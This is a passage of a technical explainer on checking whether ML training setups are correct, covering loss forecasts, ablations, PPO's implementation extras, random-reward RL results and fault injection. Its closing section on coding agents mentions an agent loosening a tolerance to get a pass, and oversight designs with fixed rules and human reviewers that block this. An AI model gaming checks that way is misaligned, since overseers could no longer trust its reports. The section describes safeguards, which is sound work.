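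BLOOM's designers fitted one to models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, mainly to choose the size of the final model. They found a = 3.01 and b = 0.046, with C measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.

The same formula gives an expected loss for BLOOM itself. Training a language model takes about 6 operations per weight per token. With 176 billion weights and 325 billion tokens, that is 3.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,970 petaflop/s-days. The forecast is therefore 3.01 × 3,970^(−0.046) = 2.06. BigScience's training notes, *tr11 176B ML*, list a logged loss of 1.98 at that point, about 4% below the forecast.

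This is fairly close for a curve based on much smaller models, but it is weak evidence that the code was correct. The loss per token depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it. BLOOM was trained on 46 languages with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so the comparison is fair only if the small models used similar data and the same tokenizer.

The small exponent also limits which faults a team can detect by comparing the loss with a forecast. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, since 2^(−0.046) = 0.969. A fault that wastes half the compute therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and one that wastes a fifth raises it by about 1%. If forecasts are typically off by 1%, a team would probably notice the first fault but not the second.

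BLOOM's clipping fault would have been even harder to find by forecasting the loss, because it barely affected the loss during training. A forecast could have revealed it only if the team had also measured the loss after merging the copies.

### When a run misses its forecast

If the loss misses the forecast, the code may be faulty or the forecast may be poor. Which is more likely depends partly on how much larger the run is than the small runs behind the forecast. Suppose the forecast used an exponent of 0.046 and the true one is 0.044. This error changes the expected loss by 0.5% if the large run uses 10 times as much compute as the small runs, and by 1.4% if it uses 1,000 times as much. A 1% miss would be suspicious in the first case but not in the second.

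The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, and the loss drops with it, so a half-finished large run will often look worse than a forecast based on finished small runs. It is safer to compare it with the small runs at the same fraction of their schedules. The small runs also need well-chosen learning rates. If theirs were poorly tuned and the large run's is well tuned, the large run may beat the forecast even with a fault.

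When the loss departs from its forecast, the timing can suggest a cause. If the loss is too high from early on, the team might check the initial weights, the tokenizer and the data. If the gap opens when the run resumes from a checkpoint, the restored state is the first thing to check. A gap that begins when the data mixture changes may be harmless, because some kinds of text are harder to predict. A loss well below the forecast also needs an explanation, since the model may have access to the tokens it should predict.

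The most useful next step is to repeat one of the small runs with the large run's code and settings, including the way it divides layers among workers. If the small model no longer reaches its earlier loss, something in the new setup is at fault, and the team can search for it with little compute. If it does reach that loss, the forecast may have been wrong, or the fault may appear only at full scale. Training a model of intermediate size can help distinguish these two cases. If its loss is also worse than forecast and its code shows no sign of a fault, the scaling curve probably bends, and the team should revise the forecast.

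A forecast based on small runs can reveal only faults that those runs did not share. If the small models had also used the same seed on every worker, they would all have learned too slowly, the fitted curve would have been too high, and the large run could have matched its forecast. At least some of the small runs should therefore use a simpler setup, such as a single processor, or a different training program.

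## Targeted ablations and control runs

A team can also test its setup by changing it. In an ablation, the team removes or disables one component and measures what changes. In a control run, the team sets up an experiment whose correct outcome it already knows, then checks that the run produces that outcome. Both are useful after a good score because they test whether the team has explained the score correctly.

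### Testing that a component does its job

Most published ablations are meant to show that a component helps. The developers train a model without it, see the score fall by a point, and keep the component. An ablation can also test whether a component is connected to the rest of the setup and does what the developers claim.

A component can improve the score in an ablation without doing what it was designed to do. Suppose a data filter should remove duplicate documents, but a bug makes it remove very long ones instead. If very long documents happen to harm training, the model will score worse without the filter, even though the filter is broken. To find the bug, the team would have to count the duplicates that remain after filtering.

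An ablation that tests correctness has five steps:

1. Write down what should change without the component, by how much, and what should stay the same.
2. Disable that component and nothing else.
3. Confirm over a few training steps that disabling it changes the calculation.
4. Train both versions with enough seeds, and spend equal effort on tuning each.
5. Compare the difference, with its margin of error, with the prediction.

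Suppose a model is meant to answer questions using retrieved documents. The team predicts that without the documents, accuracy on questions about recent events will fall from 70% to below 20%, while accuracy on arithmetic will change by less than one percentage point. If both fall by 5 points instead, the documents help in some way, but the team is wrong about how the model uses them.

The third step takes minutes. The team starts both versions from the same weights, fixes every source of randomness and trains each for ten steps. If the losses match to the last bit, the component is either disconnected or not yet active. The team loads the same initial weights because creating an extra component can use up random numbers, which changes the weights of every layer created after it. The two runs would then differ even if nothing used the component.

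### How many runs an ablation needs

Suppose the team expects a component to add 0.5 points to a benchmark score, and scores from repeated runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The spread in Limozin and colleagues' runs was larger.) With n runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n).

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. That gives n = 2 × 2.8² × (0.5/0.5)², or about 16 runs of each version. Estimating the standard deviation from the same runs raises this to 17.

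| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Typical 95% margin of error | Chance of detecting a true 0.5-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | ±1.1 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.32 | ±0.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.22 | ±0.5 | 56% |
| 17 | 0.17 | ±0.35 | 81% |

With a single run of each version, the better one would score lower 24% of the time. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so a 0.25-point effect requires about 64 runs of each version.

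Few teams can do 34 full training runs to check one component. They can sometimes use fewer by pairing runs that share initial weights and data order. If the paired scores then have a correlation of 0.5, ten pairs (20 runs) are enough. But small changes can make two runs diverge quickly, so teams should measure the correlation before relying on it.

Measuring something closer to the component usually saves more. If disabling the component should change that measurement by five standard deviations, three runs with the component and three without will detect the change about 99% of the time. In the data filter example, the team could count the remaining duplicates without training anything.

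### When nothing changes

If the score stays the same without the component, there are several possible explanations, and each has its own follow-up test.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The component is not connected | Compare a few steps from the same weights and seed | Losses and gradients match to the last bit |
| Another component does the same job | Disable both | The score falls only when both are off |
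| The rest of the network compensated during training | Disable the component in a model trained with it | The score falls, although a model trained without it does well |
| There were too few runs | Compare the margin of error with the predicted effect | The predicted effect is within the margin |
| The component works but does not help | Measure what it acts on directly | That quantity changes as predicted, but the score does not |

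Having too few runs is the easiest explanation to check and probably the most common. Suppose the measured difference is 0.1 points. With five runs of each version, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment provides almost no evidence for or against a predicted effect of 0.5. With 17 runs of each, the range narrows to about −0.25 to 0.45, which excludes the predicted effect.

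### What made PPO better than TRPO

An ablation can also show that a component people credit for a good score contributed little to it. The classic example is a comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

TRPO and PPO both try to keep each new policy close to the previous one, because the data come from the previous policy and are a poor guide to very different ones. TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping. It divides the new probability of each action by the old one, and once this ratio has moved past a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2, the loss gives no further incentive to move it in that direction. PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and many people credited clipping.

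In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine extras in the standard PPO code that the original paper had left out or barely mentioned. They tested four of these in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking tasks: rescaling the rewards, choosing the initial weights in a special way, lowering the learning rate during training, and limiting how fast the value function could change. They ran each combination with five seeds, using the best learning rate for that combination. The first three extras significantly affected the reward, and PPO reached its best results only with all of them.

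The team then separated the extras from the algorithm by testing both algorithms with and without them. Each figure is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO (with extras) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat TRPO by 501 points. The share of this gain due to the extras depends on the order of the changes. Switching from TRPO to PPO without the extras lowered the reward by 56, and then adding the extras raised it by 557. Adding the extras to TRPO first raised the reward by 259, and then switching to PPO raised it by another 242. If we average the two orders, the extras account for 81% of PPO's gain on Walker2d and 84% on Hopper. On Humanoid they account for more than 100%,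 because TRPO with the extras did better than PPO.

These figures support Engstrom and colleagues' main conclusion, that the extras produced most of PPO's gain. Their claim that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the use of extras was fixed is too strong, because TRPO with extras beat PPO by 224 points on Humanoid and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart.

They also removed clipping and searched for the best combination of extras. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, better on all three tasks than PPO with clipping and no extras. It roughly matched standard PPO on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but was 425 points behind on Walker2d. Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, but PPO can do well without it.

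Finally, the team measured whether clipping kept the probability ratios within its limit. The largest ratios regularly exceeded it. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, and that step can move a ratio well past the limit. Beyond the limit, the clipped gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the ratio back. Nobody could have learned this from PPO's final reward, which was good even though the usual explanation for it was mostly wrong.

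A later comparison was even less favourable to PPO. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, found that TRPO consistently beat PPO on their tasks, with and without such extras.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In 2025, researchers found that a language model could improve at mathematics even when its rewards were random. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The GRPO algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, so that training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

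In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
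| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each solution had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the team selected problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded solutions that gave that answer. The random reward is the most surprising case, because it carries no information about the solutions. The penalised solutions were as likely to be correct as the rewarded ones, so even if most of the rewarded solutions were correct, that doesn't explain the result.

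If a bug had made a team's grading program return random numbers, the team could have seen a 21-point gain and concluded that the grader worked. A team with a correct grader can also use random rewards as a control. The 7.7-point difference between the runs with correct and random rewards is a better estimate of what correct grading contributed than the full 29.1-point gain.

Shao and colleagues also ran a control in which every solution got a reward of 0. Subtracting the average reward then leaves nothing to learn from, so the model should not change. The model did not change, which makes it unlikely that something else in the training program was raising the score.

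The team trained ten models, and the effect largely disappeared outside the Qwen family. OLMo models improved significantly only with informative rewards, and Llama models often got worse with random or wrong ones. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from uninformative rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

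### Four explanations for the gain

One explanation is that training made the model use a skill it already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by both encouraging and discouraging the use of Python. When they made the untrained model begin each solution with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15 points to 64.4%. When they withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* reaches the related conclusion that such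 surprising results depend on whether the model can already do the task when given several attempts.

A second explanation is that the clipping rule, which GRPO shares with PPO, biases the optimization. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the average push is down. Below the lower limit, the average push is up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit is 1.2 × 85% = 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping can only push it up on average. A token at 50% can cross either limit. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

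The evidence for this bias is mixed. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and saw no robust gain, though scores without clipping did improve with some other seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards as a control run, which should produce a flat curve on average. RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO, stayed flat, while GRPO's score rose with one seed and fell with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO came to favour the one that was more likely at the start.

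By contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. The toy problem shows that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to explain 21 points. These studies also had few runs of a very erratic process, so some of their disagreement may be noise.

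The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Wu and colleagues showed models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

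The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains on them, while random rewards produced small, unstable ones at best. This supports the contamination explanation, but the experiment differed from the MATH-500 runs in other ways too. The new problems are pure calculation, and the team replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a graded one that gives partial credit for near misses. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorisation in the internals of Qwen models but not in those of Llama or OLMo. It also reports only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench.

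The fourth explanation is a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when measured properly. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

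The Python experiment roughly shows the size of this effect. With one added sentence and no training, the model reached 64.4%. Measured against that score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.4, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.1.

### Replies up to 2026

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains either, because a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved with random rewards. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But they say this model's base and teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out contamination.

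One proposed explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If a model writes G solutions to a problem and n of them are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. For 16 solutions, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, so the formula predicts little damage for weak models too. The formula also can't explain why scores rise on average, because it measures how much of the push from correct rewards is lost, and with random rewards the average push towards correct solutions is zero for any n.

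Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a cleaner test of whether the starting model matters. They took two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, so only the learner differed. The test problems were synthetic, which makes contamination an unlikely cause. Each figure is an average of 16 runs:

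| Source of the solutions | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The first row is weaker evidence than the 4.5-point average gain makes it look, because one of the later checkpoint's 16 runs accounts for 4.2 of those points. That run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The second row doesn't depend on one run, since the later checkpoint still gained about 12 points on average without its best run.

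Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised a checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. The large gain therefore required the instruction, but not real problems or an informative reward.

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left open why random rewards improved scores. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping bias and say that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

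The four explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the effect. The weak baseline seems to account for most of the original 21 points. Contamination is well documented for Qwen on MATH-500 but can't explain gains on synthetic problems. The role of clipping is still disputed.

Partly wrong rewards can be harder to notice than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A team with such a grader would probably be pleased with its score. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of the questions, the model learned nothing.

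### What other controls rule out

Random rewards are one of several controls that remove the information a model is supposed to learn from. If the score stays high anyway, it must come from something else.

| Control | Right outcome | What a different outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | Held-out score no better than guessing | Test examples in the training data, or broken evaluation |
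| Replace the inputs with blanks | Score no better than guessing from label frequencies | The answer leaks through the format, the file name or the list of options |
| Submit a trivial answer, such as all zeros | Very low score | The scoring rule is too lenient |
| Submit a known-good solution | Full score | The pipeline rejects or mismeasures correct work |

In a shuffled-label control, the team should shuffle only the training labels and test on real ones. With 10 equally common classes and 1,000 test examples, guessing gives 10% accuracy with a standard error of about 1 point, so a score of 15% would need an explanation. A pretrained model may do better than guessing because of its pretraining, so its score should be compared with its score before the control run.

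The labels must also actually be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a model's mistakes as wrong labels, but 16.4% of them turned out to be correct because some reference answers were incomplete and some equivalence checks had failed. A model trained on these labels would have received more correct information than the experiment assumed.

Wu and colleagues' truncated problems are a partial version of the blank-input control, as is the constant spectrum Liu and colleagues recommend for molecules. Blank inputs reveal shortcuts in the data, but not every kind of leak. For example, a model that has memorised the full question and its answer may fail on a blank input but still score well on the original.

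### A known-good solution sent through the whole pipeline

The first three controls in the table are negative controls, which should fail. A positive control, which should succeed, tests whether the experiment can detect success. A recent study of GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, shows why both are needed.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, had language models write kernels and measured whether the kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch's. Over 19 experiments, they found ten errors in their own measurements. Each error had led them to a confident but wrong conclusion before they noticed it.

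Several of these errors made good kernels look bad:

- A missing random seed gave the kernel under test different weights from the reference, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to be off by 140%.
- A badly chosen lower limit in the formula for relative error made three correct convolutions appear wrong by a factor of 100 billion.
- A missing argument meant that the evaluation program could not run any kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programming. Without a correction, the team would have reported that nearly all of the models' Triton kernels failed to compile.

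Running a hand-written, known-good kernel through the full pipeline detected four of the ten errors. If a kernel known to work fails, the fault must be in the pipeline. Without this control, a team could easily blame the model, because bad kernels written by the model would also fail.

But a positive control can't show that the pipeline rejects bad work. The benchmark, KernelBench, accepted any output within an absolute tolerance of the correct one. In a softmax problem, each correct value was about 0.0000025 and the tolerance was 0.01, so an output of all zeros passed. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros passed on 4 of 60 problems, but only after two faulty kernels had passed. One applied softmax to short pieces of each row, so the rows summed to 384 instead of 1, and the team considered it their best result for two days. The other appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch but wrote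 only 0.3% of its output. A correct kernel would also have passed this check, so only a negative control, such as submitting zeros, could have exposed the flaw.

The team now measures error relative to the size of the right answer, checks how much of the output a kernel has written, and tests known properties, such as softmax rows summing to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both faulty kernels.

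Two of the ten errors had hidden three real speedups in convolutions, which became visible only after the team fixed both. When a failure rate is plausible, people have little reason to look for mistakes. A positive control can expose such errors even if nobody suspects them, as long as it runs through exactly the same code and settings as the solutions under test.

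## When the combined evidence is enough to call a setup correct

No single check covers every kind of fault, so a team needs several before it can reasonably call its training setup correct. The table shows roughly what share of each kind of fault each check would catch. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these rates.

| Kind of fault | Good score | Unit tests | Single batch | Comparison with a reference | Second implementation | Checks during the run | Ablations and controls |
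|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Few | Few | Few | Few | Some | Few | Some |
| Data | Some | Some | Few | Most | Most | Some | Some |
| Loss or reward | Some | Most | Some | Most | Most | Few | Some |
| Model | Some | Most | Few | Most | Most | Some | Some |
| Optimizer | Some | Some | Some | Most | Most | Some | Few |
| Distribution | Few | Few | Few | Most | Some | Some | Few |
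| Checkpointing | Few | Few | Few | Most | Few | Some | Few |
| Evaluation | Few | Some | Few | Some | Some | Few | Most |

A good score doesn't fully settle any row. It is most useful for ruling out severe faults in the data, loss, model or optimizer, because those can stop a network from learning. But a model can still train well if a restart loses the optimizer's step count or some processors compute slightly wrong gradients. A score is least useful for the first and last rows. For example, if the scoring program accepts wrong answers, the score may be high because of that fault.

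If a trusted reference exists, comparisons with it cover six rows well. Controls cover the evaluation. No check covers the specification well, so somebody who knows what the model is for has to read the specification and work through a few examples by hand.

### Measuring false passes with injected faults

A team can replace these rough entries with rates for its own setup by using fault injection:

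1. Confirm that the check passes on the unmodified setup.
2. Copy the setup and add one known fault, such as leaving end markers out of the loss.
3. Run the check exactly as usual and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat this with other faults of the same kind, both large and small, and then with other kinds.
5. Make a change that should have no effect, and confirm that the check still passes.

The last step is to check that the injection method does not trigger the alarms by itself. Gwardys modified 190 healthy models by inserting code that passed its input on unchanged, and this caused no new failures.

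The injected faults should vary in size, because a check with a tolerance can miss small ones. The number of faults also matters, because a check that catches all 10 injected faults of one kind could still have a false pass rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 30 out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%.

A team can test the benchmark the same way, by training small models, each with one known fault, and counting how many still get a good score. This gives the team a measured value for the chance that a faulty setup scores well, which is the most important number in the single-score calculation.

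### Injected faults may be too easy

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) tested how well five tools could name the faults in a training program. It used 13 programs with one injected fault each and 9 programs with real faults from Stack Overflow. Because a program can often be repaired in several ways, the study also searched for alternative fixes and scored the tools again, giving credit for matching any of them. The figures are the average share of a program's faults that each tool named:

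| Tool | Injected, original fix | Real, original fix | Injected, any known fix | Real, any known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 79% |
| DeepFD | 31% | 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Neuralint | 31% | 8% | 50% | 22% |
| UMLAUT | 31% | 7% | 35% | 11% |
| DeepDiagnosis | 23% | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Four of the five tools did much worse on real faults under the first scoring rule, and all five did worse under the second. The samples are small, though, and naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong. The real programs also averaged 2.7 faults each, so the tools had more to find.

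Some of the "real" faults may not be entirely real. One of the nine comes from a question about a digit classifier with 10% accuracy. The accepted answer identified a likely typo in how the data were rescaled, and fixing it raised accuracy to 95%. Jahangirova and colleagues found that the benchmark's version of the fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which the answer never mentioned. A tool that named only the typo would have scored lower for missing the other changes.

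The inputs that expose injected faults also differ from those that expose real ones. Ahmed and colleagues studied 86 real bugs. For most types of fault injected before training, 50% to 60% of the test inputs that exposed the injected fault also exposed the real bug. But only 15% to 25% of the inputs that exposed either one exposed both. Suppose an injected fault changes the answers to 100 inputs, and 55 of these also expose the real bug. If those 55 are 20% of the inputs that expose either one, the real bug must affect another 175 inputs that the injected fault doesn't affect. The match was worse for faults in the data.

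Existing tools also can't inject many of the faults that occur in practice. Jahangirova and colleagues compared 305 benchmark faults with the 24 fault types that DeepCrime, a fault-injection tool, can produce. DeepCrime could fully reproduce 20% of the faults, or 43% after excluding two collections it was not designed for.

A false pass rate measured with injected faults is therefore probably too low. A team can get a more realistic rate by undoing its past bug fixes one at a time, since somebody missed each of those bugs at least once. That rate will still not account for faults that nobody has found.

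### Why a strong check can add little confidence

torchtest2, Gwardys's suite of quick model tests, passed 94% of the healthy models that it had not been tuned on and missed 22% of the faults injected into them. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.94 / 0.22 = 4.3, which would raise a team's confidence from 50% to 81%. (The 22% includes faults in models that had already failed before the injection. If every failing report counts, the suite missed 17%, and the ratio is 5.5.)

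These figures apply only to faults in the parts that the suite tests. Of the 18 real training errors published with TrainCheck, only 3 were within its reach. If a team's likely faults are distributed in the same way, and the suite always passes a setup whose fault is out of reach, the chance that a faulty setup passes is

3/18 × 22% + 15/18 × 100% = 87%

The ratio falls to 0.94 / 0.87 = 1.08, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to only 52%. These estimates are slightly too low because the suite would sometimes fail such a setup by chance, as it does with 6% of healthy models. Allowing for that raises the ratio to 1.15 and the confidence to 53%.

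Improving the suite's detection rate would hardly help. Even if the suite caught every fault within its reach, the ratio would be only 1.2. A pass is stronger evidence for a team that has written a new model but uses a well-tested training program, because most of its likely faults are in the model. If 80% of the team's likely faults are within the suite's reach, the ratio is 2.6 and a pass raises confidence to 72%.

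### Combining several checks

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if passing one check doesn't make a faulty setup more likely to pass the next. This condition fails when the checks miss the same faults.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its setup is correct, a 15% chance each of a fault in the model, the data and the distributed code, and a 5% chance of a fault that none of its checks covers. Its model tests catch 80% of model faults, and its comparisons with a reference catch 90% of data faults and the same share of faults in the distributed code. For simplicity, assume that a setup has at most one fault and that a correct setup always passes every check.

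| Checks passed | Correct | Model fault | Data fault | Distribution fault | Uncovered fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Model tests | 57% | 3% | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Two suites of model tests | 58% | 1% | 18% | 18% | 6% |
| Model tests and data comparison | 67% | 4% | 2% | 20% | 7% |
| Model tests and both comparisons | 82% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The first suite of model tests has a ratio of 1.32. Two suites together give a confidence of 58%. Counting the ratio twice would give 63%, which is too high because neither suite tests the data or the distributed code. The data comparison adds much more. Even perfect checks for the three covered kinds of fault could raise confidence only to 91%, because they would not make an uncovered fault any less likely.

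The two suites may also miss the same model faults, because some faults are hard for any suite to catch. Suppose each suite misses 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, 1% of faults would get past both. But suppose 80% of faults are obvious and both suites always catch them, while 20% are subtle and each suite independently misses half of them. Each suite still misses 10% of all faults, but 5% (20% × 25%) now get past both.

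A team can avoid these assumptions by injecting faults of one kind and running all its checks on each fault. The share of faults that pass every check is the combined false pass rate for that kind.

### Standards for calling a setup correct

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) proposes 28 tests for machine learning systems, based on experience at Google, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 7, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1. Breck and colleagues say a score of 1 may mean serious gaps in reliability, and they consider scores above 3 appropriate for mission-critical systems.

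Taking the lowest total makes sense for training setups too, because good evidence about the model doesn't make up for missing evidence about the data. But a team earns points for running a test even if the test catches few problems. Many of the tests are also about running a service, such as checking how quickly a team can return to an earlier model.

Interviews with 36 Google teams suggest that even a simple checklist helps. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that created its model's inputs had no tests. In the checklist, Breck and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, also warn against tests that compare a partly trained model with a saved result from an earlier version. When such a test fails, the cause is hard to identify, and people tend to replace the saved result without investigating.

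Reproduction by another team, a more familiar standard, can mean rerunning the original code or writing new code from the published description. Rerunning the code can show that the result was not a fluke or specific to one machine, but it will repeat most of the original faults. Writing new code also tests the original code and the description. Tran and Dang point out that a field can be excellent at rerunning code and have no evidence that its results can be reproduced with new code.

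A third view is that a claim that a setup is correct must include a specification and a tolerance to be complete. For example, a team might claim that "on 8 processors, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the gradients match the published model's to within 4%." This is the most useful standard for a team with a good result, because somebody else can test the claim. But a team that chooses the tolerance after seeing the difference can use it to excuse a fault, so the team should set it beforehand.

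### How much checking is worth its cost

A check is worth running if its expected saving exceeds its cost. The expected saving is the chance of a fault, times the chance that the check finds it, times the cost of missing it. If there is a 20% chance of a fault that would waste the whole run, and the check finds half of such faults, the check saves an average of $5 on a $50 experiment and $1 million on a $10 million run.

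| Purpose | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|
| Quick experiment | Correct starting loss, a few decoded examples, quick model tests and a memorised batch |
| Published claim that a component caused a gain | All of the above, plus controls, enough seeds, equal tuning and direct evidence that the component works as described |
| Months-long run | Comparisons with references for every part at the real settings, a tested restart, training invariants and a loss forecast |
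| Safety-relevant objective | Rewards worked out by hand, injected faults in the reward code, an independent reviewer and tests of the trained model's behaviour |

The case for checking quick experiments lightly is that most of them lead nowhere, and a team learns more from ten rough experiments than from two careful ones. False alarms also take time to investigate, and torchtest2 gave a failure or a warning for 23% of healthy models. But a fault in a quick experiment can make a good idea look bad, and nobody may try it again. The checks in the first row of the table take only minutes, so skipping them is hard to justify.

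A published causal claim needs more evidence, because other people will build on the explanation as well as the score. A fault does little harm if it lowers the scores of the two versions being compared by the same amount, because the difference between the scores is still correct. The team should therefore concentrate on the code and settings that differ between the versions.

Thorough checks are easiest to justify for a run that lasts months. Wen and colleagues cite a study of one production platform where escalated training failures took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. The main argument against a long list of checks is that expensive processors may sit idle while people investigate harmless differences. But most of the comparisons need only a few processors, so a team can run them before the large machine is available.

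With a safety-relevant objective, a fault may change behaviour that no benchmark measures, as when a penalty at Google was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The team can test for that fault quickly by putting a penalised phrase into the reasoning and confirming that the reward stays the same, then putting it into the answer and confirming that the reward falls. The team also needs to study the trained model, since a correctly implemented reward can have bad effects too. Without the direct test, the team could not tell whether bad behaviour came from the intended reward or from a bug.

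### When AI agents write the code and the tests

AI coding agents make checks easier to write and run, but they also make the code and its tests more likely to contain the same mistake. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a language model wrote both, tests written after faulty code often repeated the fault. Fault detection fell to 14%, significantly lower than when the model wrote the tests independently.

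A second agent does not necessarily solve this. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Two copies of one model also have the same training, so they are probably at least as likely to share a misreading. It is safer if a different model or a person writes the tests before the code exists.

Wen and colleagues describe how Amazon divides the work of running Plumbline between agents and people. An agent plans the checks for a new model, runs them and looks for the causes of failures. It cannot change the pass rules, which stay fixed within each version of the system. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records. A human reviewer approves the plan, decides on critical changes and confirms each problem. New checks that the reviewer accepts are added only in the next version, which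 then re-evaluates the stored records.

If the rules are fixed, an agent can't loosen a tolerance to get a pass. But the reviewer mostly looks at reported problems, and a false pass doesn't produce a report. The reviewer can notice that a check is missing from the plan, but has less chance to notice that one is too weak. Plumbline's rules against false passes reduce this risk. A team could also add a few faults to the setup without telling the agents and see whether they report them.

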